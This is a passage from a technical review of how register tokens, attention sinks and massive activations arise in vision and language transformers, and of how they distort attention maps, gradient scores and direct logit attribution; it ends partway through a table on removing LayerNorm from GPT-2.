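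Swin and PVT process images at several resolutions, and their high-norm tokens behave differently. PVT's high-norm tokens hold less information about the object than its ordinary tokens do. Their perfect position score is less informative than it looks, because a high-norm token that always appeared in the same place would also produce it.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish patches that dominate the CLS token's attention from patches with a high output norm, which Darcet and colleagues treat as the same. In DINOv2-L, some patches dominate attention without having a high output norm. This may be partly because the norm is measured at the output. Jiang and colleagues found high norms in a model of the same size, but noted that the maximum norm drops in the last layer. That layer's attention acts on tokens before the drop, so a patch could attract attention because of a large norm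 that is gone by the output. Llama models also remove their massive activations near the last layer.

### What cleaner attention maps leave out

Researchers often explain a vision transformer's output with an attention map, which shows how much the CLS token attends to each patch in the last layer. High-norm patches appear as bright spots in empty background areas. Adding register tokens removes these spots and makes the main object stand out.

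The improvement is less clear when measured. Jiang and colleagues turned the maps into outlines of the object and measured their overlap with outlines drawn by people. For DINOv2, the overlap was 38.3% without registers, 38.9% with a test-time register and 33.9% with trained registers, although the model with trained registers classified the most pixels correctly. In OpenCLIP, a test-time register raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0%.

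Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, raise a more basic problem. With registers, the output of the CLS token's attention is a sum of two parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The map shows only the weights in the first sum. This hardly matters in the small and base DINOv2 models, because most of the attention goes to patches, but more goes to registers in the large and giant models.

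Lappe and Giese compared the output from each sum alone with the full output, using centered kernel alignment, which checks whether two sets of vectors place the same images close together. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model, they matched it poorly, and the registers alone came closer. For one image, the part from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the map explained essentially nothing about the output's direction.

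That single cosine is weak evidence about what registers store, since a large constant contribution from the registers could also turn the output away from the patches' part. The alignment results are stronger evidence because centering subtracts the average over images, so a constant contribution couldn't produce the match. In the giant model, the CLS token seems to get information about the image from its registers. A clean attention map can leave out the main source of the output, whereas the bright spots at least showed that attention was going somewhere odd.

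Removing registers wouldn't fully solve the problem. Lappe and Giese found a similar separation in large models without registers, because the residual stream carries the CLS token's earlier contents forward, so the CLS token itself acts as a register.

### What registers contain

The registers' vectors look almost the same for every image. In the giant DINOv2, the register with the highest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. An earlier paper by Wang, Zhang and Salzmann took such similarities as a sign that high-norm tokens don't depend on the image. Lappe and Giese show that a few enormous channels dominate the comparison. The LayerNorm before attention makes those channels much smaller. Its learned scale for each channel must be responsible, since dividing by the vector's length shrinks every channel equally. The remaining channels can then carry information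 about the image. This differs from the Llama example, where normalization left the text-dependent channels at about 3% of the vector's length.

Several studies suggest that registers hold information about the general look of a scene. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a DINOv2 model with four registers. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 32,000. The directions specific to registers respond to properties such as lighting and motion blur.

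In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) reconstructed images from tokens to test what information registers hold. A decoder that received only the four registers recovered some color and texture but lost most objects and layout. In a second decoder, which also received all the patches, keeping the patches fixed and swapping in registers from a recolored copy of the image shifted the output's average color towards the copy's. Some of this information is in the patches too, but registers make it easier to extract. A linear probe explained 73.5% of the variance in mean color using an average of the patches, and 82.0% when the registers were added.

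Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* from a frequency analysis of register vectors. The analysis runs across the vector's channels rather than across the image, so by itself it is weak evidence about smoothness in the picture. In a more informative experiment, they added one register-based token to an image generator and scored the results with FID, which compares generated and real images (lower is better). The score was 21.2 without the token, 20.1 with a token from the same image and 21.1 with one from a random image. The gain is small, but nearly all of it depends on taking the token from the same image.

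*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that registers encode high-level concepts while high-norm patches encode texture. This result deserves less weight because the study used the small DINOv2, which has no real outliers according to both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues. Its high-norm patches were just the 2.37% with the largest norms. Also, deleting a register's five most active dictionary features reduced the similarity of the model's representations by 48%, but deleting the five least active reduced it by 47%, so the damage evidently had little to do with what the features meant.

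### How much of a register is housekeeping

A vision transformer might not use the information that a probe or decoder can extract from its registers. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested whether common tasks depend on this information. They replaced the registers after every layer with zeros, their average over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and a score for labeling image regions, for the small version of each model.

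| Registers | DINOv2 accuracy | DINOv2 labeling | DINOv3 accuracy | DINOv3 labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 71.3 | 62.0% | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7 | 25.4% | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0% | 71.6 | 62.1% | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 71.5 | 62.0% | 78.6 |
| Other images | 67.8% | 71.2 | 62.0% | 78.6 |

Only replacing the registers with zeros substantially harms performance. The register positions must contain something that resembles a register, but it needn't come from the current image. The same held for models four times as large. By contrast, replacing the CLS token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the test can detect a token whose content matters.

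Varma and colleagues found that, in the same small DINOv2, replacing one register with its mean made almost no difference, but replacing two cut similarity by about 0.50. Parodi and colleagues, by contrast, replaced all four and still found a similarity of 0.96 between the patches' original and altered vectors. The results may differ because the two teams computed the means differently or intervened at different layers. Parodi and colleagues' result is more convincing because three kinds of replacement gave similar results and the effect on actual tasks was just as small.

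Parodi and colleagues' result is also compatible with Lappe and Giese's, because they tested only small and base models, where the CLS token gets nearly everything it needs from the patches. Lappe and Giese found that registers matter most in the giant model. The task also matters. Drexlin and colleagues found that the original registers gave the best reconstructions, followed by registers predicted from the patches, with average or shuffled registers doing worse. But they trained their decoder to read registers, so this shows that the content is useful to another network, not that the vision transformer relies on it.

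Even where registers hold real information, it may be redundant. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on the CLS token and the average patch token of three sizes of DINOv2, and adding the registers to the input changed accuracy by no more than 0.16 points.

Registers therefore meet the support and generality criteria, because they keep high norms off the patches whatever the task. Whether they meet the constancy criterion depends on the model and the output measured. The giant DINOv2 can give either result. Fesser and colleagues found that its broadcast sinks add nearly the same vector to every patch. They measured the effect on patches, where most of the contribution was constant, while Lappe and Giese measured the CLS token.

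The two roles can also fall to different tokens. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that in image generators, the registers with the highest norms hold the least information, while those with moderate norms encode varied facts about the image. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that reconstructs scenes from several images, the registers are part of the task's computation because they pass global information between the images. The designers also keep these registers for later tasks.

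A typical sink in a language model, such as BOS, is a much clearer case of housekeeping than a register in a vision transformer, largely because of where the tokens can attend. A register placed at the start of a language model's input would be as constant as BOS, since it couldn't attend to the text that follows. In a vision transformer, a token that attracts attention from everywhere can also gather information from everywhere, so it can serve as both a sink and a store. Testing how much the stored information matters would require repeating Parodi and colleagues' replacement test on the giant DINOv2, where the CLS token depends most on its registers.

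## Models trained without sinks or massive activations

Overwriting part of a trained model shows what that model depends on, but not whether a model with a different design would need that part. Testing that requires changing the design and training again. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch dozens of times, usually with one change per run. Their paper gives the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but its table of settings lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 10 billion in total.

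The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. The team counted a head as having a sink if any position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average.

Changing ordinary training settings can move attention sinks and massive activations in opposite directions. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest activation to 1,848. Turning off weight decay lowered the sink ratio to 33.8% and tripled the largest activation to 12,275.

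The gated feed-forward block, which amplifies massive activations in Llama models, is not essential either. An older design without the gate gave the same perplexity, a sink ratio of 69.3% and a largest activation of 3,369. With every feed-forward block replaced by more attention, the largest activation was still 637, apparently because many layers built it up gradually.

### Sinks without massive activations

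Changing the normalization separates the two phenomena most cleanly.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

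With normalization after the block as well, the update becomes

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

Ignoring the learned scale, each block now adds a vector of length 64, so no single block can write a value in the thousands. Several blocks can still add to the same channel, which probably explains the remaining value of 520.

DynamicTanh treats every channel separately:

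$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

A huge value in one channel therefore can't shrink the others, and the near-constant vector that Llama's sinks rely on can't form in the usual way. Yet this model still has sinks at the first token, and more of them than the baseline, so sinks can form without relying on massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues take the queries-and-keys result as confirmation that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that training avoids massive activations because they have become harmful, whatever their original purpose. If the values come from an unnormalized stream, a massive activation enters the sink's value vector at full size, but that vector has to be short for the head to do nothing.

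### Massive activations without sinks

The opposite separation appeared when the researchers excluded predictions at the early positions from the training loss, though the model still read the whole text.

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
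| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Without the early positions, the sink ratio drops sharply, while the largest activation grows as much as elevenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help short-range prediction by letting a head ignore distant text.

 

But the sink ratio was measured on 64-token texts, which contain only positions excluded from these models' training loss. Training therefore did not push heads to learn when to output almost nothing at those positions, and sinks may still form beyond position 1,024. Measuring the ratio at those later positions would show whether they do.

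The result also appears to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that sinks are almost absent in small models trained on 128-token contexts. In the 7-billion-parameter series, even a 256-token context gave a sink ratio of 42.1%. Model size could explain the difference, or 256 tokens may already be long enough for sinks to form.

Head size provides a second case that doesn't depend on the scored positions. With the total width of the attention block fixed, 512 heads of dimension 8 gave a sink ratio of 11.0% and a largest activation of 1,205, while 16 heads of dimension 256 gave 52.1% and 3,429. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. The small-headed model had a worse perplexity, 10.7, but it shows that massive activations can persist when most heads have no sink.

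### Gates on the attention output

If a sink is an implicit gate, an explicit one should make it unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested many versions and found that the best one multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's normalized vector:

$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(W_g\,\tilde h_t)$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates of this kind to their model and varied what the gate could depend on.

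| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the current vector, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| From the position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

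The fixed gates show that extra multiplication alone isn't enough to remove sinks. A gate that depends only on the current token's identity does somewhat better, perhaps because some heads are idle on every comma. But the head in Gemma 7B that detects a preceding apostrophe needs a gate that depends on context, and only a gate computed from the current vector does. Each head also needs its own gate, since different heads need to be idle at different times.

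Qiu and colleagues' own experiments used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. Each activation value in this table is the maximum within each layer, averaged across layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the output, one per channel | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
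| On the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate in the last row can't fall below one half, and it leaves the sink almost intact, as one would expect if the sink serves to silence the head. This gate still provides nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so much of the benefit of gating is unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this remaining benefit to the nonlinearity the gate adds between two matrices that would otherwise merge into one.

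Gating the values nearly eliminates massive activations but leaves a substantial sink. This counts against the view that massive activations exist mainly to give heads a fixed key, because a value gate doesn't act on the keys. It fits better with *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, which holds that massive activations keep the sink's content out of other tokens, since a value gate can do that directly.

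### Extra terms in the softmax

A different remedy changes the softmax so that its weights no longer have to sum to one. The simplest version, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds one to the denominator. With $\ell_{ts}$ as the attention logit from position $t$ to position $s$,

$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ts}}}{1+\sum_{u\le t}e^{\ell_{tu}}}.$$

This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose logit and value are both zero. A more flexible version replaces the 1 with $e^{b}$, where each head learns its own $b$. Like the zero-value key bias that Gu and colleagues tested, this term gates ordinary attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the gate as $\sigma(\log Z_t - b)$, where $Z_t$ is the usual denominator.

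The learned term matters in long texts. If 1,000 tokens have logits of 0, adding one to the denominator still lets 99.9% of the output through. To cut that to 2%, the head would have to push all 1,000 logits down to about −10.8. With a learned $b$ of 10.8, it can leave them at 0. Unlike Qiu and colleagues' gate, this one depends only on how well the context tokens match the query.

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained matched models with and without the learned term. At 350 million parameters, the standard model put 11% of its attention on the first token, whose value vectors were about a third of the usual length. The model with the learned term put 0.7% on the first token, whose value vectors had ordinary length, and 53% on the imaginary token.

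The imaginary token thus receives far more attention than the sink it replaces. This is partly because the standard model could also put attention on other tokens that had little effect on the output. It put 46% of its attention on the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors in each head, and the learned term reduced this to 13%. A low sink ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model's heads contribute much to its output.

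### What equal perplexity shows

Transformers trained from scratch can predict text about as well with few sinks, or without massive activations, as with both, so neither is indispensable to language modeling. Smaller benefits could go unnoticed, because a change in perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0 changes the loss by only 0.01. Wang found average improvements of 0.005 to 0.019 from the learned softmax term, and the three training runs at 350 million parameters gave 0.001, 0.027 and 0.003. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had only one figure per design, so they couldn't distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

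Models with similar scores can also differ under other conditions. On a test of long-context skills, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 at its trained length of 32,000 tokens, and the standard model scored 79.5. After the team extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encodings, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the standard model 31.7. Gating also let a 48-layer model train at a learning rate that made the standard version diverge.

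The result for DynamicTanh may depend on the learning rate too. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* tested DynamicTanh in 2-billion-parameter models and found a loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard design, or about 29% higher perplexity. The DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at a learning rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of the standard model's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 throughout this comparison, so they may have avoided the learning rates at which DynamicTanh does badly. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies' models also differ in size and training data.

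Sinks and massive activations still matter in models that have them. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruins the model, because the rest of it developed to depend on them.

### Released models

Several released models use these designs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every head, which lets a head attend to no token. Su and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that the model has weaker sinks than the others examined and a largest activation of only 38.5. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B have both sinks and massive activations.

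Researchers disagree about whether gpt-oss has sinks on real tokens and massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that both are absent. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds both in the 20-billion-parameter version, with the sinks strongest in the middle layers. The latter paper suggests that the model still needs the first token to add a constant to the residual stream, because the learned term has no value vector and so can't add one.

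Wang's measurements give this suggestion some support. In gpt-oss-20b, the learned term takes 34% to 48% of the attention, and the first token's value vectors have ordinary length. Any sink remaining on that token would add something to the residual stream, unlike the do-nothing sinks in Llama. That could explain why some sinks survive, but not why the two papers disagree about massive activations.

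### Accident or need

Massive activations seem to be mostly an accident of how transformers are usually built. Normalizing block outputs greatly reduces them without removing sinks or worsening perplexity. They serve a useful function in a standard model, but other designs can perform the same function without enormous values.

Sinks are harder to dismiss as an accident. They nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate that can close and that responds to the current context. Qiu and colleagues' model uses such gates heavily, with an average gate value of 0.116. Gating reduces the average size of the heads' output from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the size in the standard model with its sink. Gates and sinks evidently silence heads to a similar degree.

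Clipping experiments support the same conclusion. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* capped the residual stream at 100 during training, and the standard model diverged. With gated attention, the model trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003.

However, gating removes the need for only one kind of sink. In the vision transformers where gating removed do-nothing sinks, Fesser and colleagues found more broadcast sinks. Giving the model a separate pathway for shared information reduced the broadcast sinks.

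Outlier features also remain in Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss. In a 24-billion-parameter model with gated attention, channel 304 is large at every token, but the learned scale after normalization is as low as 0.004 for that channel. The channel therefore contributes little to the input of later blocks, as expected if its role is rescaling. Adding a gate after each normalization step suppressed the outlier and raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

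In these newer models, an idle head may not show the usual signs. Researchers can instead check the gate's value or the share of attention that goes to the extra softmax term.

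## Errors in attributing outputs to heads, neurons and tokens

Attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among its heads, neurons or input tokens. Removing each part in turn and measuring how much worse the output gets is slow, so researchers often take shortcuts such as reading attention weights, following gradients, or projecting a component's output onto the token scores. Housekeeping tends to make these shortcuts misleading, because a part that looks very active can add almost nothing to the output, and one that looks inactive can change how much all the other parts contribute.

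### Attention weights

Anyone who took attention as a measure of relevance would have to conclude that BERT's separators, which receive over half of it in some layers, are the most important tokens in the text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that the weight is only one of two factors in what a head adds. The other is the vector it multiplies:

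$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" measures a token's contribution by the length of its transformed vector after multiplying by the attention weight, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. The paper ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT-base and found that separators contribute little despite their large weights. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector.

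| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token at the start | −0.34 |
| Comma or full stop | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The two factors cancel mainly on the tokens that act as sinks. This result supports Clark and colleagues' no-op reading more directly than their own gradient test did, because it comes from measuring what the head adds. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank has a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but almost none (0.06) with its attention weight.

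The correction has to use absolute sizes. In the earlier worked example, a sink with a value of length 0.05 took 98% of the attention, and three tokens with values of length 1 shared the rest. The sink's attention weight is 148 times that of each other token. Multiplying the weights by the value lengths reduces this ratio to about 7 (0.049 against 0.0066), so the sink still ranks first. We can tell that the head is idle from its total output, which is at most 0.07, but a heatmap that rescales each head's contributions to sum to one would hide that. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) accordingly scores heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention.

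Length also doesn't reflect direction, so two long contributions that cancel each other both look important. Nor does it show whether a contribution varies with the input. The broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers have values of ordinary length, so a length-based measure would count their contributions in full, even though they add nearly the same vector to every image.

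### Attention rollout

Attention weights describe one layer at a time. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace a late layer back to the input tokens. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the residual stream as an equal partner, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde A^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)}, \qquad A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 W^{(l)}_{\text{att}} + \tfrac12 I$$

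In a small model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word. For attention rollout, the correlation was 0.71. But that model had no causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, where tokens can't attend to later ones, rollout will give more weight to the first tokens.

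A sink makes this much worse. Suppose every later token gives the first token a share $a$ of its attention in every layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so credit that reaches it never leaves. After $L$ layers, the credit remaining for all other tokens together is

$$\left(1-\frac{a}{2}\right)^{L}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, this is about 3% after 12 layers and 0.01% after 32. Rollout would then attribute almost all of the prediction to a token whose value vectors are close to zero.

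Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalizing for how many tokens each position can see. This corrects for the mask but not for a sink, which draws far more attention than the mask alone would give it. Rollout also assumes that attention supplies half of each new vector, but a layer of idle heads supplies almost none. Using the measured lengths of the heads' contributions and the residual stream should fix most of the problem for sinks with short values. It would still not account for the feed-forward blocks, which rollout leaves out.

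In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use raw attention weights but learn how much each head should count. They mask random parts of 2,000 prompts, 32 times each, and fit one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts how much each masking changes the model's answer. The fitted scores match methods that need many maskings for every new text, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging attention over heads does badly. However, a single coefficient can't distinguish what a head does on different tokens. If a head copies names and otherwise attends to a full stop in the prompt, its attention to the full stop counts as much as its attention to a name.

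### Gradients and relevance scores

Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Chen and Yao measured such gradients in four pretrained models and in their own, at the normalized input to each attention block. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, which can't affect where that token attends.

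A researcher who used these gradients as importance scores would rank the first token far above the rest. One step further back, in the residual stream, most of the amplification has gone, since normalization shrinks the gradients of long vectors. The score thus depends heavily on where in the block the researcher reads it. (These are gradients of the training loss, to which every later token adds. For a single prediction, the excess may be smaller.)

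Multiplying the gradient by the activation, another common score, runs into a different problem. Normalization discards length, so replacing $h$ by $1.01h$ doesn't change what a block computes from it. It follows that

$$h\cdot\nabla_h f = 0$$

for anything $f$ that depends on $h$ only through normalization. The credits of all the channels must sum to zero, however much the vector matters. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe the general problem as "relevance collapse". Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back from the output and splits it among the inputs of each layer, avoids the collapse by treating the normalization's divisor as a constant.

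Attention sinks are also a problem for LRP. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP, an LRP variant, to study why Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models preferred a wrong token to a correct one on standard benchmarks. BOS and other special tokens often got disproportionately large scores. The researchers put this down to attention sinks and left these tokens out when scaling the rest. The remaining scores were informative, since masking about two top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to flip the model's choice. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) goes further and drops begin-of-text and formatting tokens from all its attribution scores.

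Dropping special tokens makes attention heatmaps readable, but a fixed list of these tokens will miss sinks on ordinary punctuation, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. If a head becomes active because its attention moves away from BOS, that move is also part of why the model gave its answer, and a heatmap without BOS can't show it.

### Credit for a signal that other heads remove

Direct logit attribution works on components instead of tokens. The logits are $\sqrt d\, rW_U/\lVert r\rVert$, where $r$ is the final residual stream and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into token scores. (The mean that LayerNorm subtracts doesn't affect the argument.) Because $r$ is a sum of the components' outputs, the method can give each output $c$ its own term:

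$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \sqrt d\,\frac{c\,W_U}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

This assumes that what a component writes is still there at the end. Janiak and colleagues found a head for which it isn't. Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers and 512 channels. To track how much of an output $b$ remains in a later state $a$ of the stream, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

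which is 1 if all of $b$ is present and 0 if none is. For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio is about 1 after the head writes and stays there through the second layer. The third layer's attention block then cuts it to 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output.

These heads respond to what L0H2 wrote. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the six heads' value vectors, the ratio after the third layer stayed at 0.91. They interpret this erasure as the memory management that Elhage and colleagues suspected. But they didn't identify anything that reads L0H2's signal before it disappears, so that interpretation is still a conjecture.

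The effect on attribution is large. Across 30 text samples, L0H2's attributed effect on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions had a correlation of −0.702 with that of the erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depends on L0H2. The fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the effect attributed to the erasing heads offsets about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

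To show how misleading this can be, the researchers found tokens whose scores L0H2's output consistently raises and, for each token, wrote a prompt that it would naturally continue.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
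| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

In all four cases, direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit for the right answer. The team then fed L0H2 activations from unrelated text, 300 times per prompt, without changing the attribution method. L0H2's credit stayed about the same, so it still appeared to favor "bottom" over "top" even when its input had nothing to do with a cupboard. The same test drastically changed the credit of the four heads with the most credit on the respective prompts.

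Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 makes no direct contribution to these predictions. The prompts alone don't establish this, because a head that always pushed towards "bottom" would also pass the swap test, and its push would be real, like the constant preference for frequent words that Macocco and colleagues found in outlier channels. The conclusion also depends on the erasure measurements, which show that most of L0H2's push is gone before the model makes its prediction.

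Their remedy is to average over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels a fixed preference for particular tokens, and to use activation patching, which captures what later components do in response. Averaging helps less when all the answers in a dataset are alike, such as all names. Patching measures the net effect but doesn't identify which later heads did the erasing. The study covers one head in one small model, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Llama models must have a version of it at the first token, where late blocks cancel the massive activations that early blocks wrote, but researchers seldom analyze predictions made there.

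### Neurons that act through the final normalization

Direct logit attribution can also give a component too little credit. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2's last layer that have very large output weights but barely affect any particular token's score. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies their function.

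GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the 768 channels of the residual stream to 50,257 logits, one per token, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output makes the final residual vector longer, so normalization divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits together.

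Suppose the final vector has length 100 and three candidate tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The model gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. A neuron then adds a vector of length 75 in one of the silent directions, at right angles to the rest. The length becomes 125, the logits fall to 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 80%, 16% and 3%. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of zero, even though it made the model less confident while leaving the ranking the same.

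Removing the component and normalizing again gives its full effect on the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) \;-\; \sqrt d\left(\frac{1}{\lVert r-c\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert r\rVert}\right)(r-c)\,W_U$$

The second term is the change in how strongly everything else affects the output. It is usually small for an ordinary neuron but accounts for nearly all of a confidence neuron's effect.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final LayerNorm's divisor allowed to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements didn't differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases holding the divisor fixed eliminated most of the effect. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

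One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, is especially active on repeated text. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of ordinary text, so the model could predict the second copy very confidently. During the second copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

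To find out what drives the neuron, they switched off induction heads, which detect repetition, by making them attend only to the first token. Heads in the model normally do this when inactive, so it should cause less of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe than setting the output to zero would. Switching off one induction head lowered the neuron's activation considerably, and switching off two more as well brought it close to its level on unrepeated text.

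Confidence neurons affect all kinds of predictions, so they meet the generality criterion for housekeeping, but they fail the constancy criterion because they are useful only if they respond to the model's confidence.

Measuring the effect both ways reveals these neurons. A quick first check is to compute the share of a neuron's output weights that lies in directions $W_U$ ignores. Both methods are harder to apply before the last layer, because the neuron's output passes through many normalization steps and later blocks can read those directions.

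### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The same second term makes direct logit attribution inexact for every component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error and then removed its cause in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They define a component's direct effect as its full effect with the final normalization recomputed. Stolfo and colleagues use the same phrase for the effect with the divisor held fixed, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

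The removal works as follows:

1. Replace the divisor in one LayerNorm with a constant, the average standard deviation over a batch of text.
2. Fine-tune the model until the loss settles.
3. Repeat, first for the feed-forward blocks, then for the attention blocks and finally for the normalization before the token scores.

Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model. A penalty on differences in scale between token positions also keeps training stable. The removal took 300 fine-tuning steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered text collection, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. On the unfiltered collection, GPT-2 XL's average loss was 130 because of extreme errors on a very small number of texts.

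For every attention head in GPT-2 small, the team compared its attributed effect on the correct token's logit with its direct effect. The error is the average gap between the two, as a percentage of the average direct effect.

| GPT-2 small | Error of direct logit attribution |
|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% |
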